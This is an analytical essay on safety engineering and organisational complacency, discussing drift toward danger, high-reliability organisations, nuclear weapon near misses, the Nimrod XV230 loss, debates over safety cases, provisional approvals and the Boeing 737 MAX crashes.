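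In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the conditions for the accident to separate decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, truck loads, berths, timetables and crew work patterns. Each department was trying to do its own job efficiently, and none could easily see how its choices combined with the others'.

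Rasmussen argues that defence in depth can hide this kind of drift, because breaching one barrier has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose a chemical plant needs its three independent barriers ten times a year, and each barrier fails one time in 100. The plant should have an accident once every 100,000 years on average. If one department lets its barrier lapse, the average interval falls to 1,000 years, but nobody sees any difference. If a second department does the same, the interval falls to ten years.

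A larger safety margin may not help for long, because people tend to use it up. Rasmussen gives ships' radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. Safety campaigns can counter this tendency, but only while they continue. He prefers to show people where the limits are and let them practise near them, because working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a wide margin that shrinks unpredictably. That advice suits a pilot in a simulator better than an operator whose first mistake could destroy the plant.

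*Safety paradoxes* (2000) describes the edge of safety as the most dangerous place to operate and, in many industries, the most profitable. This profit is a plausible incentive to drift towards the edge, but the drift itself is harder to prove. Rasmussen relied on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, and courts do not investigate companies that drifted and then recovered. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the pattern. Because the simulation is based on Rasmussen's own description, it shows that his account is coherent, but not how often drift happens.

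### When nothing goes wrong

Success can also remove the information people need to stay careful. The psychologist James Reason pointed out in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that managers constantly see the results of production, while the only result they see from successful protection is the absence of accidents. A cut in the maintenance budget appears in the accounts within a year, but the harm it does may take decades to show.

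A hypothetical small airline makes 20,000 flights a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. A new manager cuts maintenance spending, which triples the risk. The airline then has about a 74% chance of going five years without a fatal accident, compared with 90% without the cut. Roughly three in four managers who did this would leave after five years with lower costs and no fatal accidents, and their successors might well copy them.

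The safest industries have the least of this feedback. In *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, the physician and safety researcher René Amalberti ranks activities by risk of death, from Himalayan mountaineering at around one in 100 to scheduled airlines, nuclear power and European railways at around one in a million. In a 2001 article on almost totally safe transport systems, he argued that small errors help people learn to control risk, and that trying ever harder to eliminate them can eventually make such a system less safe. A crew with no practice in recovering from mistakes may be slow to recover when one occurs.

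There is little direct evidence for this mechanism, because accidents are so rare that researchers also have little data. A very low accident rate does not inevitably lead to a decline in safety. Scheduled airlines have stayed very safe for decades, partly by studying minor incidents that an industry with more crashes might ignore.

### Can organisations stay alert?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling.

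Perrow thought that adding backups might make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact. He also thought that an organisation running a tightly coupled system with many interacting parts has conflicting needs, because people on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises but tight coupling requires strict central control. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

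Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to manage such demands. On US aircraft carriers, they found that authority moved from senior officers to experienced juniors when flight operations became busy. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of these "high-reliability organisations", including a preoccupation with failure, which means treating small errors as signs of larger problems. In one example, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended the seaman the next day.

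The seaman's commendation shows how an organisation can reward people for reporting bad news. But researchers chose these organisations for their good records and had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether less reliable organisations had the same habits. A carrier crew also handles many landings a day and sees plenty of small mistakes. Staying alert may be harder at a plant whose emergency systems start once in ten years.

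The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both positions in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's position, because the military had strict discipline, many backups and strong reasons to prevent an accident. Sagan still found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

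A backup could also create a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar was due to an attack or a broken link. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar station, commanders would have lost contact with both and might have concluded that an attack had begun. Sagan also found that secrecy and fear of blame limited what the military learned from such events.

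Sagan judged that the history supported Perrow's view better. La Porte objected that his group had described how unusual organisations work and had not claimed that any organisation could rule out accidents. Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon by accident, and the officer at Volk Field stopped the fighters, so one can read that incident as a near disaster or as a safeguard that worked. Sagan's cases show that discipline and backups failed to prevent dangerous surprises. They do not establish how often such surprises happen, because a search through decades of military records would probably find some close calls even in a well-run force.

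The number of serious accidents with nuclear weapons is disputed. The US military counts no more than 32, but the journalist Eric Schlosser says its list contains errors and omits important events (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, 2023). In one of the closest calls, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, attributed the escape to "the slightest margin of chance", as quoted by Dan Drollette, an editor at the Bulletin. Yet *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014) observes that nuclear-armed countries commonly regard the decades since 1945 as a success. McDermott (2026) warns that deterrence may fail in future even though it has lasted so far, especially as memories of Hiroshima fade. The near-miss experiments suggest why people who know about these escapes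 may still feel reassured.

### Chronic unease

Reason used the term "chronic unease" for a lasting wariness about risk, the opposite of complacency. In 2014 Laura Fruhen, Rhona Flin and Robin McLeod proposed that in managers it consists of vigilance, a tendency to worry, pessimism, flexible thinking and the ability to imagine what could go wrong. Fruhen and Flin then interviewed senior managers about these traits and how the traits affected their behaviour. Interviews can show what managers believe and say they do, but not whether worried managers have fewer accidents.

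Near-miss reporting measures more directly what managers can change. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's records of problems during uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance. This is encouraging, although leaders may also talk more about safety after a run of problems, when there are more near misses to find. Managers also need to focus their worry on particular risks, because a manager who is equally uneasy about everything gives staff no reason to check one valve before another.

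### Complacency or reasonable confidence?

Reducing effort can be correct when the risk has fallen. Suppose two plants halve how often they inspect a safety valve that can stick without anyone noticing. Plant A has fitted a better valve, while Plant B has only gone ten years without an accident. A valve that sticks remains stuck, on average, for half the time between inspections, so the chance that it is stuck when needed is roughly the yearly fault rate multiplied by half that interval in years.

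| | Faults per year | Time between inspections | Chance that the valve is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plants before | 0.12 | 1 month | 1 in 200 |
| Plant A after | 0.012 | 2 months | 1 in 1,000 |
| Plant B after | 0.12 | 2 months | 1 in 100 |

Plant A has cut its risk to a fifth of what it was while doing half the work, and Plant B has doubled its risk. If the valves are needed only once in 20 years, both plants will almost certainly go another decade without an accident, so their accident records will look the same.

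An investigator can do so from documents written when the decisions were made. The most useful evidence is the reason managers gave, and whether they could have given the same reason if the plant were dangerous. Plant B's managers could have, because a plant with bad valves would probably also have had ten quiet years, but Plant A's could not, provided their tests would have exposed a bad valve. The investigator should also check whether managers judged the valves against the original standard or against the last exception they had allowed, and whether they had decided in advance what finding would make them restore the inspections. If such a finding came and they changed the limit instead, as NASA did with the O-rings, that is strong evidence of complacency even if no accident has followed.

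Hindsight can also bias investigators. Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged managers by results that were due to luck, and an inquiry after an explosion might do the same. The inquiry could guard against this by giving reviewers the files from several plants, most of which had no accident, with the outcomes removed. If they rated the plant that exploded no worse than the others, the explosion would be weak evidence that its managers had been unusually careless. Rasmussen points out that people hardly ever follow work instructions to the letter (civil servants can go on strike by doing so), so broken rules alone would not prove unusual carelessness either.

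## Do safety cases reduce complacency or add to it?

Writing a safety case should make people less complacent, because they have to explain why they believe a system is safe and let a reviewer challenge their reasons. But a finished case can also give people a reason to stop looking for hazards. The inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, found that this had happened.

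### The loss of Nimrod XV230

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the loss of Nimrod XV230 in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The aircraft had just refuelled in mid-air over Helmand Province. Within 90 seconds, the crew had warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another bay. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people aboard. The crew could not have put the fire out because it was in a part of the lower fuselage they could not reach, which had no automatic extinguishers.

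Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led a two-year review for the defence secretary. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, and the review identified a tank overflow during refuelling as the most likely source. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm, which Haddon-Cave saw as normalisation of deviance.

The Nimrod safety case should have caught the danger. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write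 it and very few people there knew it existed. The ministry signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. The safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes.

The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* relays the review's finding that this assumption turned the safety case into a "tickbox" exercise. Even 30 years without such a fire would, by the 3/n rule, exclude only fire rates above about one every ten years across the fleet. The early part of the record also came from younger aircraft. By 2006 the RAF had used its Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq,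 and had repeatedly postponed their retirement.

The assumption also made the safety case look like stronger evidence than it was. The people who wrote it trusted the flying record, so they did not look hard for hazards. Anyone who then read the case alongside the record would have seen two reasons to believe the aircraft was safe, even though the case largely restated the record.

### From safety cases to "Risk Cases"

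Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many were too long, obscurely worded and far too expensive for the risks they dealt with, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Project teams routinely hired outside consultants to write the cases, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, while the people who flew and maintained it contributed little. For older aircraft, the consultants searched decades-old design documents and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age.

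The remaining faults relate more directly to complacency. Authors wrote safety cases to satisfy a requirement, using a repetitive format that tended to produce the answer the customer wanted. They argued that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound, and the document then went unused.

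Few of these complaints were new. Five years before XV230 caught fire, Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had described similar problems with safety cases. One witness, a former railway inspector, told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "Risk Cases", to remind people that their job was to manage risk, not assume safety. The armed services would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers, and each aircraft type would have one concise case for its whole life. He also adopted advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not.

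The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but the ministry's online safety manual still uses the term "safety case". The name probably matters less than who writes the case. A consultant could fill a Risk Case with the same padding, and a Nimrod mechanic would have known about leaking fuel under either name.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the purpose of a safety case. She advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people wanted the US to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. She responded with a paper criticizing them, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). In her view, people who set out to argue that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion and overlook evidence against it.

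Leveson (2014) argues in *NYTimes*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, that reviewers have the same bias. For the infusion pump described earlier, a reviewer might read 300 careful pages on overdoses and air bubbles, find every step sound, and never ask what happens if the pump stops without an alarm, because the safety case doesn't cover it.

Leveson would rather rely on rules drawn from past accidents and on rigorous hazard analysis, in which engineers search for ways the system could do harm. Finding a new way the pump could hurt a patient counts as success in that analysis, whereas it makes the job harder for someone writing a safety case.

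She also doubts that regulators can provide the missing scepticism. A European regulator once told her that his industry's systems had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the applicants' probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. A safety case may also give people unjustified reassurance if nobody has time to challenge it, and staffing levels vary widely. Norway had about 100 well-qualified staff to check 105 offshore installations, while American agencies had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58.

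In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. This does not show that other methods are less prone to it. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who replied in the same thread, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf were not badly affected too. His question is awkward for Leveson, who cites civil aviation as an industry that does well without safety cases. She could answer that detailed rules leave those engineers less room for this bias.

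Detailed rules can also create false confidence. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review with the same title as Leveson's paper, Peter Wilkinson points out that a rulebook implies that anyone who follows it will be safe. Wilkinson had regulated North Sea oil for HSE for ten years and had helped develop its safety case regime, so he was defending his own work. He agrees that confirmation bias is a danger and says that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for that reason. If he is right, the benefit of safety cases depends heavily on a capable regulator, which supports Leveson's doubts about adopting them in a country with too few inspectors.

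The two sides are closer on method than they appear. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) accepts much of the criticism and proposes that safety case writers pause after each level of the argument to look for reasons it might be false, much as engineers search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0. They would begin these checks while the design could still change. His simplified insulin pump example makes the method easy to follow but does not test whether it produces safer pumps.

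### Would a better safety case have saved XV230?

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but he considers safety cases invaluable. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Haddon-Cave is probably right about the aircraft. Anyone who compared the positions of the fuel and the hot pipes could have seen the danger. But a competent hazard analysis of the kind Leveson prefers would presumably have found it too, so Haddon-Cave's conclusion supports careful work more than it supports safety cases in particular.

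It also leaves open how often people do the work properly. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, addressed this in a reply to Leveson on the mailing list. He saw no reason why properly done safety cases shouldn't be better than detailed rules. With rules, he argued, someone still has to judge whether they suit the system, and a rulebook has no place to record that judgement. But he was not convinced that any industry consistently used safety cases properly, with railways as a possible exception. He compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everyone drives at 50, and wrote that at some point he would have to stop calling it a safe car.

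### The North Sea record

Britain's offshore oil industry should offer better evidence than a single aircraft, because it adopted safety cases at a known time. Lord Cullen recommended them after the Piper Alpha platform fire in 1988, and the regime began in the early 1990s. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) states that major accidents kept recurring before then and have since stopped.

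The strength of this evidence depends on how often disasters happened before the regime. If they happened once every ten years on average, the chance of going 28 years without one, with no improvement in safety, would be about 6%. If they happened once every 20 years, it would be about 25%. Britain also introduced the regime just after a catastrophe, and the years after an unusually bad one tend to look better even if nothing is done.

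Even if the risk did fall, other changes could explain it. Wilkinson describes everyone involved as determined to prevent another Piper Alpha, which might have made companies more careful even without safety cases. Cullen also recommended keeping some detailed rules alongside safety cases, so the two approaches operated together.

Leveson had suggested the opposite in a 2011 paper, that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. However, the HSE figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they cannot show whether accidents became more or less common when it was introduced.

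Less serious events are more frequent, but they are also hard to interpret. *Hazards*, a campaigning magazine, reported HSE figures from December 2010 in which offshore releases of oil and gas had risen from 61 to 85 in a year. The head of HSE's offshore division called such releases a key indicator of how well the industry was controlling the risk of a major accident. Companies clearly still had lapses under the regime. But if releases happen independently, a change that large would occur by chance about one time in 20. A single year's rise also cannot show what would have happened without safety cases. Injury rates are even less useful because, as Wilkinson notes, they do not track the risk of a major explosion.

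Comparing countries does not solve the problem. Leveson points out that Britain's good workplace safety record began at least a century before safety cases. Countries also do not divide neatly into those that use safety cases and those that do not. Hopkins, in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, observes that American refineries and chemical plants must already have a framework for keeping their safety controls working, which is one part of what a safety case requires.

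### What research has found

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research on safety cases and judged the evidence for their value to be weak. All three worked at the University of York, which did much to develop the method, so their judgement is not a hostile one. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They also regard reports of successful big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

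A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra found good support for the claim that Britain's safety case regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Views were mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. As Wilkinson quotes it, the review suggests how safety cases could help, but it does not measure accidents.

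Habli and colleagues stress that a safety case should be compared with other uses of the same money and effort. The £400,000 spent on the Nimrod's safety case could have paid for engineers to inspect the aircraft. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safer. A safety case that found a few minor hazards could therefore still make a system less safe if writing it took people away from more useful work.

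A controlled trial of safety cases would be very hard to run, because few companies would pay to assure the same system twice. Habli and colleagues instead want researchers to test rival explanations of how safety cases change what people do. In one proposed study, engineers would assure aircraft software with a structured safety case, a log of hazards or the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. The researchers would compare how well the engineers understood the ways the software could cause harm, and then count safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar software that controls wheel brakes, but might help with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground.

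Smaller experiments could test Leveson's objection directly. Rae proposed testing which errors reviewers catch, whether an explicit argument helps them, and how far they can be "primed" to believe that a system is safe. For instance, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed design, one with a persuasive safety case and the other with only the technical documents. If the first group found fewer flaws, that would be good evidence for Leveson's view.

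### Safety work that cannot change a decision

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They find it in the history of accidents and in everyday safety work. In the extreme case, a review would end in approval whatever the reviewers found, so its approval is no evidence of safety.

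The review can still do harm if people relax afterwards. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems have a dangerous flaw, that engineers fix every flaw the reviewers find, and that approval makes operators less watchful, which doubles the chance that a remaining flaw causes an accident. The expected number of accidents then changes as follows:

| Type of review | Flaws left | Danger of each flaw | Accidents compared with no review |
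|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | normal | the same |
| Approves everything | 50 | doubled | twice as many |
| Finds half the flaws | 25 | doubled | the same |
| Finds 80% of the flaws | 10 | doubled | 60% fewer |

In this example, a review has to find half the flaws to offset the complacency it causes. The doubling is invented, and the research contains no measured figure to replace it. But the table shows how Haddon-Cave and Leveson could both be right, since a good safety case can make a system much safer and a poor one can leave it more dangerous than no case at all.

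Before work on a safety case begins, the people responsible should therefore name a finding that would lead them to refuse approval. For the Nimrod, they might have written that the aircraft would not fly if fuel could reach a hot pipe in a bay where nobody could put out a fire. An inspection could have checked for this. The ministry accepted the safety case with 40% of the risks unresolved or poorly controlled, so an open risk of a catastrophic fire was evidently not enough to make it refuse.

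Naming the finding afterwards is much less useful, because anyone can then choose something that did not happen. The finding must also be one that the planned work could produce if the system were dangerous. For example, a team that promised to ground the Nimrod if a wing fell off would have met the wording of the test but learned nothing about fuel leaks. Someone must also have the authority to refuse, and be realistically able to use it when a fleet is already flying and commanders want it over Afghanistan.

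A regulator that rarely refuses approval is not necessarily ineffective. If its staff become involved early, designers may correct faults long before they ask for permission to operate. An investigator should therefore also check whether the safety work led engineers to change designs, impose limits or delay launches. If ten years of safety cases have led to none of these, either every design was sound from the start or the reviews had no effect.

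## What makes a safety judgement provisional in practice?

An approval can also turn out to be wrong after a system has started operating, so someone needs to be able to withdraw it. Calling the approval provisional does not give anyone the power to do so. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* quotes a 1994 British railway regulation that required anyone who had prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate". An operator who never thought a revision appropriate could claim to have complied without ever making one.

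### The five parts

A safety judgement is provisional in practice only if it has a stated scope, recorded assumptions, an expiry or review date, events that trigger an earlier review, and a person with the power to withdraw approval. For the infusion pump described earlier, a hospital's approval might look like this:

| Part | Invented wording for the pump | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
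| Scope | Adult wards only, with version 4 of the software | Staff send pumps home with patients, and nobody asks whether they are still safe |
| Assumptions | Nurses answer an alarm within ten minutes | The hospital cuts night staff, and nobody connects this with the pump |
| Expiry date | Approval ends on 31 March 2028 unless the safety committee renews it | The pumps stay in use because nobody decides anything |
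| Triggers | Any overdose, any software change, or a month in which nurses miss the ten-minute limit for more than one alarm in 100 | Evidence of danger accumulates while everyone waits for the expiry date |
| Authority | The head of medical devices can withdraw the pumps the same day, and the hospital keeps enough of another model to replace them | Everyone agrees that there is a problem, but the pumps stay in use |

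*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) recommends that the scope also state how long the system will be in use. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety manual, ASEMS, covers most of the other parts. It suggests listing the assumptions in a separate document that specialists agree well before the safety case report, which lets them object before a deadline is close. Its triggers for revision include structural repairs, a new operating environment, inspection findings and use beyond the original design life. The last would have applied to an aircraft like the Nimrod, whose retirement the RAF kept postponing.

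The manual leaves the timing of routine reviews to each project. Under the manual, the Defence Safety Authority can remove the approvals needed to operate equipment, but a safety case may conclude that a system is not safe enough and still leave the "duty holder" to decide whether to use it. Commanders may have good reasons to accept such a risk in war. But a person who needs the equipment for tomorrow's mission is badly placed to decide whether to withdraw it, so someone else should have that power too.

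### Scheduled reviews and urgent orders

Regulators of established industries already use parts of this approach, in different combinations.

| Regime | Subject of the review | Timing | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic safety review of a nuclear plant, as in Britain and France | The whole plant, including ageing and changes in safety standards | Usually every ten years | In 2011 the French regulator let a reactor at Fessenheim continue only if its owner thickened the concrete base |
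| Thorough review of a British offshore safety case | The whole safety case for an installation | At least every five years, or when the regulator directs | Hard for outsiders to see, because the operator does the review and reports to the regulator |
| Airworthiness directive | A particular unsafe condition in a type of aircraft or part | Whenever the regulator finds one | In 2013 the US regulator grounded American Boeing 787s for about three months after battery failures |

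Scheduled reviews suit slow changes, such as corrosion or gradually rising regulatory expectations, but they are too slow for sudden discoveries. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, and only a ten-yearly review would find it, it would go undetected for five years on average.

Nuclear regulators therefore also act between reviews. Kelly and McDermid cite an account of Sweden shutting down five reactors because of an unexpected design problem. In 1992, steam escaping at the Barsebäck plant stripped insulation from pipes, and the debris began to clog the strainers in the emergency cooling system. Four other reactors had a similar design. A fixed review schedule would not have prompted the shutdown. Periodic reviews are still needed, because a directive aimed at a single fault would not reveal that a plant as a whole had fallen behind modern standards.

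When an approval has an expiry date, the plant must stop unless someone renews the approval. British and French nuclear licences have review dates instead. They do not end automatically when a review is due, so a plant keeps running unless the regulator intervenes. A review date therefore favours continued operation when the people responsible are busy or reluctant to decide.

Approval can also come in stages. Before the Sizewell B reactor entered service, its operator presented separate safety cases for loading fuel, generating power for the first time and exporting power to the grid, as Kelly records. Each permission covered only the next step, so the regulator could stop the project without withdrawing a permission already in use.

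### Tracing a broken assumption

When an assumption fails, engineers have to find every claim that depends on it, which is hard if the safety case is hundreds of pages of prose. Kelly and McDermid use a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. They demonstrate the method on the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

The computer must respond within five seconds. Two independent pieces of evidence support this claim. An analysis of the software gave a worst-case response of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the tool that they used for the analysis. They trace the consequences as follows:

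1. They mark the analysis results as unreliable.
2. They follow the links upwards to the claim of 2.7 seconds, which has lost its support.
3. They continue to the five-second claim, which still has the tests to support it but is weaker than before.
4. They repeat the analysis with a corrected tool and get, for example, 2.9 seconds.
5. They revise the lower claim to 2.9 seconds and leave the five-second claim unchanged.

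The margin between 2.9 and five seconds keeps the problem from affecting claims higher in the argument. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone. If the new result had been six seconds, it would have undermined the claims about reactor safety that depend on a timely shutdown.

A failed assumption can also affect claims below the point where it appears, because they rely on it too. Kelly and McDermid's software marks everything that a change might affect, and an engineer decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each decision that a claim is unaffected, because a wrong decision could hide the consequences of the change.

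*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool that automates some of the work of rechecking an automated driving system's assurance case after a change. In the paper's example, a change directly affects four claims, which the tool always rechecks. It rechecks five others only if the new results differ from the old ones.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed linking the claims in a safety case to operating data. Engineers revise the claims in such a dynamic safety case when the data contradict them. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes a cycle in which engineers identify the main doubts, monitor something measurable that bears on each, analyse whether confidence should change, and respond.

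Some responses to a failed assumption or a fall in confidence can be written in advance as rules. In one of Habli's examples, part of an argument assumes that air traffic density will stay below a set limit. If density reaches that limit, the software removes every branch of the argument that depends on the assumption. Another rule gives an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim falls below a threshold. But removing a branch does not stop any aircraft, so someone must still have the authority to act on the result.

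Researchers disagree about how strongly a single bad reading should count. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes raising or lowering confidence in a claim as evidence arrives. It contrasts this with an earlier approach in which any breach of a safety indicator refutes the associated claim. The stricter rule makes a breach harder to explain away but could cause many false alarms. Under the graded approach, a long run of good readings could outweigh one serious warning, unless engineers had decided beforehand how much each should count.

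A dynamic safety case also depends on someone having written down the relevant assumption. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety argument may rest on an unstated assumption that drivers heed the buzzer. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it instinctively, and software that checks only the recorded assumptions will not detect the problem.

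Engineers may also have been reluctant to revise safety cases because they saw revision as an admission of failure. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that an argument which needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with. Anyone who holds this view has a reason to avoid looking for revisions that a safety case might need.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

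The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could set it off at the wrong time. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and use an existing emergency procedure to stop it.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after MCAS, which the pilots' manual did not mention, repeatedly pushed its nose down. According to Good Morning America, American investigators found that the crews in this crash and the later one faced many alarms at once. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX report* discusses a 10-second test scenario that a Boeing test pilot had found "catastrophic". The assumption about pilots was therefore doubtful before the aircraft carried passengers.

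On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an airworthiness directive telling crews how to respond. It completed a risk analysis on 3 December. According to FlightGlobal, the analysis found that the fault, if left uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The usual target for critical systems is one failure in a billion flying hours. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, that target would allow less than one such crash over the life of the fleet.

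The FAA did not ground the aircraft. It had warned crews, and Boeing was working on a software fix. The near-term risk may also have looked small. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the next three months among the roughly 350 aircraft then flying would have been just under 1%.

But the analysis relied on much the same assumption that the crash had called into question. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, and nothing else in the calculation changed, the estimate would rise from 15 crashes to 150.

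The crash was evidence that the estimated crash rate was too low. The fleet had accumulated fewer than 300 aircraft-years when it happened. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash so early was no more than about 3%. Unlikely accidents happen, and analysts study an aircraft type most closely after it has crashed, so this did not prove that the assumption was false. But it was a good reason to test the assumption with ordinary crews in a simulator before relying on it again.

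On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the type's two crashes to 346. China grounded the type the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that the FAA later played down its December 2018 analysis, saying it had used the analysis to validate a decision.

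The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), prepared by Democratic staff, blamed the crashes on several failures, including "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

The approval of the 737 MAX had several of the five parts. The FAA had the power to withdraw it, and the Lion Air crash triggered a review. But a trigger should also have a default consequence. For example, the FAA could have decided in advance that if a crash cast doubt on an assumption about pilots, the aircraft would be grounded until tests with ordinary crews supported that assumption. The FAA could still have made an exception, but it would have had to give a reason.

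### Objections to provisional approval

Investors dislike approvals that a regulator can withdraw. Suppose a nuclear plant should run for 60 years, with a review every ten years, and each review has a 5% chance of closing it. It would face five reviews before the end of its planned life, so its chance of lasting that long would be:

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

Lenders would probably charge more for the risk that a regulator could withdraw approval and close the plant, or refuse to lend. Permanent approval would not entirely remove the risk of closure, since an accident or a change of government could also cause it. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing the grounds for withdrawal and raising concerns early. Late objections can be very expensive. Kelly describes a plant at Sellafield whose designers made a firm proposal before considering the safety case. Safety staff found serious hazards in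 that proposal and then in its replacement, and only the third redesign was acceptable.

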